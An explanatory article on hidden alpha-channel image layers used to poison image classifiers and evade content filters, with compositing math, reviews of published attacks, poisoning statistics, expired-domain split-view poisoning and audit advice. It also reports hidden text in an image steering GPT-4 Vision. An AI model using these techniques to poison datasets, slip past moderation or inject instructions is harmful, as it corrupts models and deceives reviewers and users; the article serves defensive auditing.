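# Hidden image layers as a way to poison image classifiers, and how to audit a dataset for them

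## How one file can show a person and a classifier different pictures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category such as "cat" or "bridge". Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect a large set of pictures, label each one with what it shows, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The trained program is called a model, and the labeled pictures are its training set. The model learns errors from wrongly labeled pictures, so careful teams have people open at least a sample of the files and check that each label fits.

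That check depends on the reviewer seeing the same picture the model will train on, which is the case for most files. But if a file has a transparency channel, the reviewer can see one picture while the model trains on another. The reviewer can then approve a label that is correct for the first picture but wrong for the second.

An attacker can use such a file for evasion or for data poisoning. In an evasion attack, the file goes to a trained classifier, which gives a wrong answer about that file but is otherwise unaffected. The file has to fool anyone who looks at it while the classifier is in use. In data poisoning, the file goes into the training set and damages the model itself, which can change how the model classifies pictures the attacker never touched. In this case, the file has to fool whoever checks the training data.

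### Transparency, and the colour the file leaves out

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. For each pixel, the file records the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), usually as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 scales them to between 0 and 1, which makes the arithmetic easier. When all three values are equal, the pixel is grey, with black at 0 and white at 1. Before a model can use the picture, code called the loader must turn the file into an array of these numbers.

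Some file formats add a fourth value, alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). PNG, TIFF, WebP and HEIF files can carry an alpha channel, but JPEG files cannot. According to the manual of GIMP, a free image editor, a GIF file marks a single colour in its palette as transparent, so each pixel is either fully opaque or fully transparent, while PNG also allows partial transparency.

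A screen cannot display transparency. It displays colours, so the viewing program has to mix each partly transparent pixel with some colour behind it. This mixing is compositing, and the colour behind is the backdrop. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, give the standard formula, which in simpler letters is

P = αC + (1 − α)B

where C is the colour stored in the file, α the alpha value, B the backdrop colour and P the colour a person ends up seeing. The file supplies C and α, and the viewing program supplies B. A programmer's blog post, *PNG alpha channel processing*, quotes the PNG specification on this point: the file defines the foreground and the transparency mask, "but not the background image". So a transparent PNG has no single correct appearance until somebody chooses a backdrop.

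Viewing programs use different default backdrops. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) reports that the main web browsers use white, as do thumbnails in macOS Finder and the Windows 10 file explorer. Windows 10 Photos uses a dark grey (64 out of 255), and Preview on the Mac uses a lighter grey (150). A Mac user who sees a thumbnail in Finder and then opens the file in Preview therefore sees it on two different backdrops.

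Most vision models accept three numbers per pixel, because their developers trained them on ordinary RGB pictures, so the loader has to turn four numbers into three. It can composite the picture onto a backdrop, as a viewer does. *AlphaVAE* (2025), a paper on generating transparent images, uses this method to compare two pictures with a standard three-channel network. It composites both onto black and onto white, and averages the two results. Alternatively, the loader can discard the alpha values and keep the stored colours, as nearly all the systems in Xia and Chen's survey did. This is equivalent to setting α to 1 everywhere in the formula, so the backdrop disappears and the model receives C.

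One pixel is enough to show the effect. Take a stored grey of 0.10, nearly black, with an alpha of 0.50:

| How the pixel is read | Backdrop B | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser, white | 1.00 | 0.05 + 0.50 × 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Mac Preview, grey | 0.59 | 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.59 | about 0.34 |
| Windows 10 Photos, dark grey | 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.25 | about 0.18 |
| Black backdrop | 0.00 | 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.00 | 0.05 |
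| Loader that drops alpha | none | stored value | 0.10 |

A person who opens the file in a browser sees a medium grey, while the model receives something close to black. The file is not corrupted, and every program in the table has handled it in a defensible way.

### A "Z" that looks like a "K"

When the stored colours and alpha values vary from pixel to pixel across a whole grid, the two readings can be two recognisable pictures. Xia and Chen illustrate this with a file of 5 × 5 pixels. The first two columns below show the file's contents, row by row. The third shows what a person sees on white, and the fourth, which follows from the same formula, shows what a person would see on black.

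| Row | Stored colour C | Alpha α | Seen on white | Seen on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0 |
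| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the stored colours, the zeros form the hidden image, a black "Z" on mid-grey, which a loader passes on if it drops the alpha channel. When the file is displayed on white, the 0.5 values form the visible image, a grey "K", and the "Z" disappears completely.

The visible "K" shows no trace of the "Z" because pixels with different stored colours can look the same on white. The second pixel of row 1 belongs to the "Z" and has a stored colour of 0, but at half opacity on white it appears as 0.5. The second pixel of row 2 lies outside the "Z" and has a stored colour of 0.5, which also appears as 0.5 because the pixel is fully opaque. Fifteen of the 25 pixels have an alpha of 0, which makes them invisible on every backdrop, but the loader still reads their stored colours.

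On a black background, the "K" is no longer legible, because only three grey pixels show and the rest of the grid is black. On the dark grey background of Windows 10 Photos, the "K" is still visible but degraded, with seven of its ten pixels darker than their surroundings and three lighter.

### What concealment requires

The file in this example works only on white, and that is typical. The compositing formula puts tight limits on which pairs of pictures can share a file and where the deception holds, and those limits give an auditor something to test for. They are easiest to see after subtracting B from both sides:

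P − B = α(C − B)

Since α lies between 0 and 1, the visible value always falls between the stored value and the backdrop. Transparency can therefore move a pixel's colour towards the backdrop, but never beyond it or away from it.

On a white backdrop, the hidden image can't be brighter than the visible one at any pixel, because blending a stored pixel with white never darkens it. Where a pair of pictures breaks this rule, alpha would have to exceed 1, which no file can store. Alpha stays at 1 instead, and the hidden image shows through at that spot. On a black backdrop, the hidden image can't be darker than the visible one at any pixel. This matters for video, because Yi and colleagues found that most players default to black. An auditor who looks only for suspiciously dark stored pictures will miss those made for a black backdrop.

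Xia and Chen demonstrate the leak with a visible cat and a hidden husky. They measure it by histogram overlap, the share of pixels in two images that match in brightness, regardless of position. On a white page, the dog is plain to see at 20 per cent overlap, a silhouette at 5 per cent and invisible at zero. They conclude that concealment needs two fully separate histograms, which is a stricter condition than the formula sets. The formula compares the two pictures position by position, and a hidden image can be darker at every position while sharing many brightness values with the visible one. In their own "Z" and "K" example, both pictures contain at least ten pixels at 0.5, an overlap of 40 per cent, yet the "Z" is completely hidden on white. Separate histograms are therefore a sign of a hidden layer but not a requirement, although this example is only a 5 × 5 grid and the two conditions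 may usually occur together in photographs.

**Colour.** A pixel has one alpha value, which scales red, green and blue together. On a neutral backdrop (white, black or any grey), writing the formula once for red and once for green and subtracting gives

P(red) − P(green) = α(C(red) − C(green))

and likewise for the other pairs. If a visible pixel looks reddish, the stored pixel must be reddish too, at least as strongly. A hidden green field cannot pass as a visible red barn. Only where the visible image is grey do these differences drop out and leave room for an unrelated picture, which is why the published attacks use greyscale images or grey patches inside colour ones. One of Xia and Chen's examples is a colour street scene in which only the black-and-white face of a speed-limit sign has a second reading.

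A small exception is any area where alpha is exactly 0. The stored colour there has no effect on what appears, so it can be any colour. The white margin around a logo may be such an area. An auditor therefore can't treat colour in the stored picture as proof that a file is clean.

**Backdrop.** Show the same pixel on two backdrops, and the difference between the results is

P₁ − P₂ = (1 − α)(B₁ − B₂)

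With white and black as the two backdrops, this is simply 1 − α. In the worked pixel, 0.55 − 0.05 gives 0.50, as it should. If a file looks exactly the same on white and on black, every alpha value in it must be 1, the stored colours are the visible colours, and there is no hidden image. Xia and Chen arrive at the same place from the attacker's side: for a loader that drops alpha, they find no solution that keeps up the deception on white and black together. (They name iPhone Photos as the real program where this would matter, though their own list of viewers gives it a white backdrop. Default backdrops are worth checking on the machines reviewers actually use.)

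The converse does not hold, since plenty of innocent files also change with the backdrop. Any logo with a transparent surround does.

The hidden image may leak only a little into view on grey backdrops between white and black. McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, report this leak as the main weakness of their method. They had to match the two pictures roughly in tone, often by hand, and the hidden layer of a file prepared for a light screen theme became visible on a dark one. Xia and Chen reduce the leak by keeping the hidden image very dark. A stored value near 0 adds almost nothing to the mix on any backdrop, so on grey a person sees a dimmed copy of the visible image with little of the hidden one.

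How well this works on grey is less certain than their paper suggests. Their numerical evidence is that the mean squared difference between the intended picture and the picture on grey stayed below 0.08. At 0.08, the typical error would be about 0.28 per pixel, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. The true figures may be far smaller, but the bound alone does not show that an attentive reviewer would miss the difference.

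### Where the idea came from

People were making images that change with the background well before anyone used them against classifiers. In June 2015, Netflix posted a promotional image for its series *Daredevil* on Twitter. It showed the hero in civilian clothes in the timeline and in costume when a user clicked to enlarge it. The Next Web's *How to make magically transforming Twitter images* (2015) explained that both views came from a single PNG with transparency. Hobbyists call a closely related kind of image a "Mirage Tank". A question on the MathWorks forum, *How to generate an ARGB Mirage Tank?*, describes it as a PNG that shows one image on a white background and another on a black one.

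The effect also occurs by accident. In *Dark Mode and Transparent Images*, Eden (2020) describes an illustration in GitHub's app that had black text on a transparent background. In dark mode, most of the text disappeared against the app's dark background.

In all these cases, two people, or one person at two moments, see different things because two viewers use different backdrops. In the security research, a loader that uses no backdrop takes the place of one of the viewers. McKee and Noever, at the US company PeopleTec, described this in January 2024. They tried it on captioning models and object classifiers, and trained a small classifier on doctored files. Xia and Chen, at the University of Texas at San Antonio, presented AlphaDog at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. The university had already publicised the work on 10 October 2024, in *UTSA researchers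 reveal oversight in AI image recognition tools*.

It is hard to say which group came first. AlphaDog does not cite McKee and Noever, and its reference list dates the project's own website to 2023. The two groups may well have found the same gap independently, which would suggest that it is not hard to find. In the slides for their *AlphaDog* talk (2025), Xia and Chen credit visual cryptography, a technique in which two apparently meaningless images form a readable one when overlaid. In October 2025, Yi and colleagues extended the idea to video as α-Cloak, citing AlphaDog as their starting point and adapting it for players with black backgrounds.

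### How hidden layers differ from adversarial perturbations

The better-known way to fool a classifier is the adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker changes a picture's stored colours too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern chosen to make a particular model give the wrong answer. The person and the model receive the same picture, and the error comes from what the model has learned. A hidden layer causes them to receive different pictures, so the model's label may be correct for the picture it receives. For example, "husky" is the correct label if the loader passes the model a picture of a husky, even if a person who opens the file sees something else.

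A perturbation has to suit the model it targets. When the attacker cannot inspect that model, finding one can take hundreds or thousands of trial queries, as Xia and Chen point out, and the result often fails on other models. *MissClick* (2026) tested perturbations on models that locate where to click on a screen. With pixel changes limited to 16 steps out of 255, perturbations made for one model steered a second model to the attacker's chosen spot in fewer than 9 per cent of cases. Perturbations can also be fragile. In the same experiments, JPEG compression or a light blur reduced the targeted success rate to below 5 per cent. The attack had not been tuned to survive either treatment, however, and *MissClick* warns that a tuned one might.

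An attacker can use a hidden layer without querying the model or knowing anything about it, as long as the loader drops alpha. Light blur does little to prevent the attack, because a classifier can still recognise a slightly blurred husky. This is also why papers on the technique so often report success rates of 100 per cent. Such a figure mostly reflects whether the loader drops alpha, and it would be much the same for a poor classifier and an excellent one if both could recognise the hidden picture.

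Anyone protecting a training set has to deal with hidden layers when the file is converted to numbers, before it reaches the model. Training a model to resist perturbations does nothing about a hidden layer, and a more accurate model will only learn the hidden picture more faithfully. Image-scaling attacks, in which a different picture appears when a program shrinks a large image, also exploit a step before the model, but they need no alpha channel, so a check on transparency will not find them.

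## How a hidden picture makes a training label wrong

A classifier learns from pairs of a label and the array of numbers that the loader produces from an image file. The annotator who chooses the label never sees that array. The annotator sees the displayed colours, P in the compositing formula, while a loader that drops alpha passes on the stored colours, C. An annotator can therefore label the displayed picture correctly and still produce a mislabelled training example.

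Take a file that McKee and Noever made. On a white page it shows an aeroplane, but its RGB values show a pram. Whether its label is wrong depends on what the labeller looked at and on what the training program reads:

| | Training program reads the composited image | Training program reads RGB only |
|---|---|---|
| **A person labels the composited image** | "Aeroplane" on aeroplane pixels: correct, if both use the same backdrop | "Aeroplane" on pram pixels: **mislabelled** |
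| **A program labels from RGB only** | "Pram" on aeroplane pixels: **mislabelled** | "Pram" on pram pixels: correct, though it looks wrong to a person |

An ordinary hand-labelled dataset is likely to fall in the top right cell. Xia and Chen showed their files to 20 people, who all named the visible picture and noticed nothing odd. Of the 100 recognition systems they examined, 98 drop alpha. The 20 people were a small sample from one university campus, and the survey did not include any training runs. Still, only an unusual annotator or an unusual loader would avoid the mismatch.

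Many teams now let a model write the first draft of their labels, and that model may describe the hidden picture. McKee and Noever hid Ferrari's horse emblem under the logos of Heineken, Ford, Yahoo and other brands, and several captioning models described a Ferrari logo. If the training program composites such a file, the label is wrong, but a reviewer who opens the file can see the mistake. If the training program drops alpha, the label is right for the classifier but looks wrong to the reviewer. A careful reviewer who changes "pram" (the hidden picture) to "aeroplane" (the visible one) turns a correct pair into a mislabelled one.

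Compositing during training is not enough to make the top left cell safe, because the backdrop also matters. Of the two systems in Xia and Chen's survey that composite, one uses a black backdrop and the other a white one. If an annotator views a file on white and a training program composites it on black, the label can describe a different picture from the one used in training.

### What the classifier learns from one file

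Suppose the aeroplane file goes into a training set with classes for both aeroplanes and prams. The annotator has labelled it "aeroplane", but the loader drops the alpha channel, so a partly trained classifier receives the pram pixels. It gives "pram" a probability of 0.95 and "aeroplane" 0.02.

The training procedure scores that answer with a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the labelled class a low probability. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is −ln(u), where u is that probability. For this file the loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. For an ordinary aeroplane photograph that the model recognises with a probability of 0.95, it is about 0.05. The mislabelled file therefore contributes as much loss as about 76 such photographs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, point out that the slope of this loss also grows without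 limit as u approaches zero. As a result, the examples whose labels the model finds least plausible have the most influence on training, and these often include wrongly labelled ones.

The network can reduce the loss by linking the general features of prams, such as wheels and a hood, to the label "aeroplane", or by memorising this one picture as an exception. If the set also holds thousands of correctly labelled prams, the network is more likely to memorise the picture, which networks are very good at doing. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters changed 40 per cent of the labels in five classes to a similar class, such as truck to automobile. After 40 passes through the data, a small vision transformer (a common type of image network) repeated the wrong label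 for 99.3 to 100 per cent of the mislabelled training pictures that the experimenters tracked.

A single file may therefore do little harm beyond its own wrong label, but many files with hidden prams can change what the model learns about the whole class. The model then misclassifies ordinary photographs of prams, including JPEGs, which have no alpha channel. The attacker needs transparency only during training, so checking for transparent files once the model is in use is too late.

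The errors also appear in a different class from the files that cause them. Someone who investigates why the model mistakes prams for aeroplanes will find nothing wrong in the pram folder, and will see only aeroplanes in the aeroplane folder, where the poisoned files are. If the classifier has no pram class, the main harm may be the loss of a useful aeroplane example, unless the classifier is given pictures of prams in use.

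### How such files get in

An attacker may not need access to the project. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, note that someone can leave poisoned pictures on the web for a data-collection program to scrape. An attacker can also submit them to projects that accept contributions. Xia and Chen mention outside testers, who cannot see a new model's decisions but can supply images for its development.

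Hidden layers suit an attacker who can supply pictures but not control their labels, because an honest annotator will supply the wrong label. The reverse situation is better studied. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on auditing labels, observes that crowd annotation gives outsiders control over labels but not over pictures. Distillation, in which one model trains on another's labels, does the same.

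A commercial supplier controls both the pictures and the labels, and the buyer's main protection is to check a random sample. This normally works well. If 0.5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the buyer opens 500 files, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them is mislabelled. With hidden layers, the buyer is just as likely to open a bad file but will approve it because its label looks correct.

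An insider can simply change a label, but the next person to open the file may notice that it doesn't match the image. If the insider uses a hidden layer instead, the label still matches the picture that person sees, so nothing looks wrong.

An attacker can also replace a file after an annotator has labelled it. A dataset that lists web addresses instead of storing the pictures is exposed to this for as long as people download from those addresses. A hidden layer helps only if someone checks the replacement by eye. Otherwise, the attacker can use any other picture.

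### McKee and Noever's training experiment

McKee and Noever trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on two classes of passenger aeroplane pictures that looked identical to a person. The files in the second class, which they named "Blended Attacks", hid a mushroom cloud. The trained model separated the two classes with 100 per cent accuracy. Xia and Chen list data poisoning among the uses of their files but did not train a model on them, and Yi and colleagues tested detectors that were already trained.

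If the network had received the images as a person sees them, it could not have told the classes apart and should have scored about 50 per cent on classes of equal size. The result is therefore good evidence that the network receives the hidden picture during training and learns from it.

McKee and Noever's test does not show that the files damage a model, because it did not involve wrong labels. The hidden-cloud pictures had their own class, so their label matched what the network read. The task was probably also easy. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix combines one background picture with every file in a folder. If they built the class that way, every file in it gave the network the same cloud, so the network only had to recognise one repeated picture.

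They do not report how many pictures they used, how they divided them between training and testing, or how the model performed on clean photographs. A follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2024), describes the earlier work as having demonstrated dataset poisoning, which claims more than this experiment supports. A direct test would put the hidden-cloud files in the ordinary aeroplane class, train models with several proportions of them, and measure errors on normal photographs of aeroplanes and clouds. It would also need a larger dataset with more classes, where each planted file competes with more correct examples.

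### How many wrong labels it takes

Research on wrong labels in general can fill part of this gap. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines label flipping as altering labels while leaving the data unchanged. A hidden layer changes the data instead, but the training program still gets the same kind of pair, a picture of a pram labelled "aeroplane".

The comparison is not exact, because hidden pictures are mostly greyscale, and those made for a white page are often very dark. A network might link the wrong label partly to that dark grey look. If so, the figures below overstate the effect on ordinary colour photographs of prams.

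Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, varying the amount of wrong labels. In the random version, a wrong label was equally likely to be any of the other nine classes. In the class-dependent version, the error rate depended on the true class.

| Type of error | No wrong labels | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% accuracy | 75.3% | 58.5% |
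| Class-dependent | 90.5% accuracy | 83.0% | 73.7% |

When 40 per cent of labels are wrong at random, 60 per cent of the pictures in each class still have the right label, and each wrong label appears on only about 4.4 per cent. A model that learned only the most common label for each kind of picture would still answer correctly. Much of the lost accuracy comes from memorising the mislabelled pictures, and Wang and colleagues found in a test with more wrong labels that accuracy fell as training went on.

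Class-dependent errors may look milder in the table because of how researchers count them. The usual scheme for CIFAR-10, which *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* also follows, changes labels in only five of the ten classes. If Wang and colleagues did the same, their 40 per cent rate makes only about 20 per cent of all labels wrong. The right comparison is then 73.7 per cent for class-dependent errors against 75.3 per cent for random errors, which nearly removes the difference.

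These are large amounts for an attacker to plant, since 20 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures is 10,000 files. Smaller amounts have been easier to study on simpler models, where the effect varies a lot with the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests with 5 to 20 per cent of labels flipped in two collections of small greyscale pictures. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. One of the two linear models lost up to 6.6 points, with the largest loss at 10 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence of how a deep network would respond.

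**Chosen errors.** An attacker who picks which labels to change needs to change fewer of them. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Steinhardt and colleagues, in which changes to 3 per cent of a training set reduced test accuracy by 11 per cent despite strong defences. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) treats the choice of labels as an optimisation problem and finds that changing 5 per cent of them can be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Both are general attacks on accuracy, so a team would probably notice them when testing the model.

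Errors aimed at one class are harder to notice. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which used acoustic data instead of photographs, relabelled 48 "truck" examples as "car", 0.5 per cent of the training set. The trained model then classified trucks as cars 95.7 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 88.4 to 100), while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

The paper explains the unchanged accuracy with a bound. If a class makes up a share β of the examples, getting all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β, as long as the other classes are unaffected. Trucks were about 3 per cent of the data, so the loss could not exceed about 3 points, which the paper puts within normal variation between training runs. In a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, getting one entire class wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.1 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor check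 for this kind of poisoning, and an auditor should ask for the accuracy on each class.

The size of the effect needs confirming. If 48 labels are 0.5 per cent of the training set, the set has about 9,600 examples and roughly 290 trucks, so the experimenters changed only about one truck label in six. It is surprising that the remaining correct labels were not enough for the model to recognise trucks reliably. If a model trained on the original labels was already poor at recognising trucks, that could explain both this failure and the unchanged accuracy.

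*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) also found that the damage was uneven for photographs. After label flips and image replacement, confusion between cats and dogs rose by 320 per cent in ResNet50, a widely used image network. Because the experiment combined the two methods, it cannot show how much of the damage came from the label flips.

The number of files needed to poison a classifier with hidden layers probably depends less on the size of the whole dataset than on how many genuine examples it has of the hidden class. Fifty hidden prams could affect a classifier trained on 300 real ones but have little effect on one trained on 30,000. Noever and McKee chose satellite pictures for some of their examples partly because overhead datasets are smaller and easier to poison. They add that replacing a faulty model on board a satellite may be difficult.

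### Single pictures, backdoors and clean-label poisoning

An attacker may want the model to misread just one picture, such as a photograph of a particular person. In a simple method that Shafahi and colleagues describe, an attacker who controls the labels adds that picture to the training set with the wrong label, and the network memorises it. They set this method aside because a human reviewer who labels what they see would prevent it. A hidden layer removes that protection, since the reviewer labels the visible picture and the network memorises the hidden one. In principle one file could be enough, which is a reason not to dismiss even a few suspect files. But the network would memorise a grey and probably dark version of the picture, so it might still classify the colour original correctly. McKee and Noever's experiment does not test whether it would.

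A backdoored model is accurate on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. An early example is *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues (2017). According to Shafahi and colleagues, *BadNets* trained a network on mislabelled pictures that carried a special pattern, and the network learned to associate the pattern with the label. Another attack from the same year needed only about 50 training examples.

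A reviewer can easily reject a poisoned picture when its label is visibly wrong. An attacker could get the same picture past the reviewer by hiding it, along with its trigger, in a file whose visible picture fits the label. The attacker would still have to give the model an image containing the trigger later, but that image would not need to be a transparent file.

An auditor should not assume that the poisoned examples will all be in one class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* makes this point about FLIP, an attack that creates a backdoor by changing only labels. FLIP's method of choosing labels does not limit the changes to one original class or one new label, even if they often end up concentrated there.

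**Clean-label poisoning.** In *Poison Frogs*, the label is correct for both the person and the model. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of, for example, a dog picture. It still looks like a dog, but the network's internal description of it resembles that of a particular fish. An honest annotator labels it "dog". When the network learns to classify this picture as a dog, it can start classifying the fish as a dog too.

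Shafahi and colleagues first tested this by training only the last layer of a network. One poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They caution that the conditions favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it was certain to fit them all. When they trained all the layers, on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned picture failed. With 50 pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended into its colours, the attack worked about 60 per cent of the time.

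The blending in those 50 pictures does not involve the alpha channel. A person and the model receive the same pixels, so flattening the files would not remove the attack. The attacker must know the model and its parameters. Creating a hidden mislabel doesn't require that knowledge, but the label then plainly contradicts the pixels the model receives, and algorithms for finding label errors are designed to detect such contradictions.

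## Which datasets and systems are exposed

A hidden picture can do harm only if a transparent file reaches a program that drops the alpha channel and someone trusts how the file looks on a screen. Xia and Chen surveyed how common such programs were, but they did not trace how files get to them. A user can upload a file directly to a website that screens pictures automatically. The route into a dataset scraped from the web is less direct, and there may be no way to get such a file into the system behind a car's camera.

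Xia and Chen saved attack images as PNG, TIFF, WebP, SVG and GIF files and tested them on the systems in their survey. Every system accepted PNG, and nine of the cloud services accepted none of the other four formats. Only ChatGPT-4 and Wolfram's image identifier read SVG. A system that could not read a format returned an error, which ended the attack. An audit can therefore start with PNG files, but it should also check TIFF and WebP files if the loader reads them.

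### Content filters

A content filter is a classifier that decides whether an uploaded picture may appear on a website. Human moderators usually look only at pictures that the filter flags or users report.

An attacker could get past a moderation filter by pairing an offensive visible image with a harmless hidden one. The filter would approve the harmless picture, and other users would see the offensive one. Xia and Chen describe this threat to the moderation tools of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and to ModerateContent, a service that many websites use to screen incoming pictures. They say such filters could let through hate speech, pornography and graphic violence.

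Xia and Chen did not directly test the attack on image moderation. ModerateContent is not among their 100 systems, and the examples they describe are of animals, politicians, an X-ray and a road sign. The nearest result is from Amazon Rekognition, a general recognition service, which identified Barack Obama with 99.9 per cent confidence in a file that people see as a picture of Joe Biden. If Amazon's moderation product uses the same loader, the attack would work there too, but a company can use different code in different products. Xia and Chen reported the problem to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which replied that they were working on it, so current versions of these services may behave differently.

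An attacker could also reverse the pairing and hide an offensive image in a harmless visible one, which could cause a website to remove a picture in which its users see nothing wrong. The attacker might give such a file to a campaign or a business and wait for it to post the picture. A moderator who opened the file would not understand why the filter rejected it.

Colour in the visible image limits what the file can hide, so most offensive photographs are poor candidates for this attack. Black-and-white photographs, drawings and screenshots of text are better, and much hateful material takes the form of text. An operator with limited time could start by checking grey uploads that have transparency.

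A hidden layer conceals text from the person who uploads the file, but any safeguard that reads the text can still act on it. In a 2024 demonstration by Noever and McKee, a file showed a portrait of Thomas Edison and hid an instruction to tell a joke about Tesla cars, and GPT-4 Vision told the joke. In another example, the model suggested improvements to hidden code. It refused when the hidden text asked for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types.

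#### What happens to a file after upload

Many websites convert the pictures they receive. Whether that protects the filter depends on the order of the steps:

| What the service does with a transparent PNG | Filter reads | Other users see | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and publishes the original, with a filter that drops alpha | Hidden image | Visible image | Yes |
| Filters the original by dropping alpha, then composites it and publishes a JPEG | Hidden image | Visible image | Yes |
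| Composites it into a JPEG, then filters and publishes the JPEG | Visible image | Visible image | No |
| Drops alpha to make a JPEG, then filters and publishes the JPEG | Hidden image | Hidden image | No |

Converting uploads to JPEG is no protection if the filter has already examined the original. If the service makes the JPEG first, the filter and the users get the same picture, whichever method of conversion it uses. (Dropping alpha would ruin many honest logos, so a service has its own reasons to composite.)

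Netflix's *Daredevil* picture changed with the background on Twitter in 2015, so at least one large platform has kept the transparency in some uploads. Platforms often change how they process uploads, and an example from 2015 is weak evidence of what any of them do now. Someone outside the company can upload a harmless transparent picture, download it and check whether the alpha channel is still there. This test shows what other users receive, but only the operator can say which copy the filter read.

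These conversions also matter to anyone who collects training pictures from a platform. If the platform composites every upload into a JPEG, that removes the hidden image before the collector downloads the file.

#### Damage through the filter's training data

An attacker could also try to change what the filter learns. If annotators label files "acceptable" when they contain hidden offensive pictures, the filter may learn to accept similar material. McKee and Noever suggested this attack but did not test it.

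An attacker could poison a filter without access to its training set if the service retrains the filter on its moderators' decisions. Suppose an offensive picture gets past the filter because the filter reads the harmless hidden image. Users report the picture, and a moderator marks it "offensive". If the service adds the original file to the next training set and the loader drops alpha, the filter learns from a harmless picture labelled "offensive". Nobody appears to have tested how much damage this would do, and a large filter would need many such files before it changed noticeably.

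*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that someone can poison a safety filter with ordinary pictures. The researchers worked on a private copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They replaced 1,000 pictures labelled "unsafe" in the dataset (0.00025 per cent of the total) and trained a model on the result. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to reject one particular picture, and they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

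The experiment showed that a person who can change a few pictures, and none of the text, can control how a filter treats a chosen target. However, those pictures had no hidden layers, and the experiment made a filter reject a chosen picture, not accept offensive pictures in general.

### Datasets made of links

Many of the largest image datasets provide web addresses instead of image files. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on them therefore has to download them from the original websites, often years after the makers compiled the list.

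Nobody can look through five billion images, so dataset makers leave much of the selection to models. They often use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and discard the pairs with low scores.

A filtering model may catch a hidden layer or miss it, depending on its loader. Suppose the file with a visible aeroplane and a hidden pram is captioned "aeroplane". A filtering model that drops alpha compares the pram with the caption, finds a poor match and rejects the file. One that composites the file finds a good match and keeps it, so the mislabelled example reaches any training program that drops alpha. Teams are therefore exposed when they filter with one program and train with another, even if each program is reasonable on its own.

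#### Replacing pictures after the makers have checked them

An attacker can avoid that filter by changing a picture after it has passed. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different files at the same address. The attacker needs control of the website, and the simplest way to get it is to buy the domain name after the owner stops paying for it.

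Carlini and colleagues measured how many pictures were available in this way. They looked up each domain in ten datasets four times, from two locations in both May and August 2022, and counted it as expired if every lookup failed. They then checked the prices of the expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the share of the dataset they could have bought, multiplied by the dataset's size.

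| Dataset (release) | Pictures | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
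| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 per cent of its pictures were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the early domains had expired in that time.

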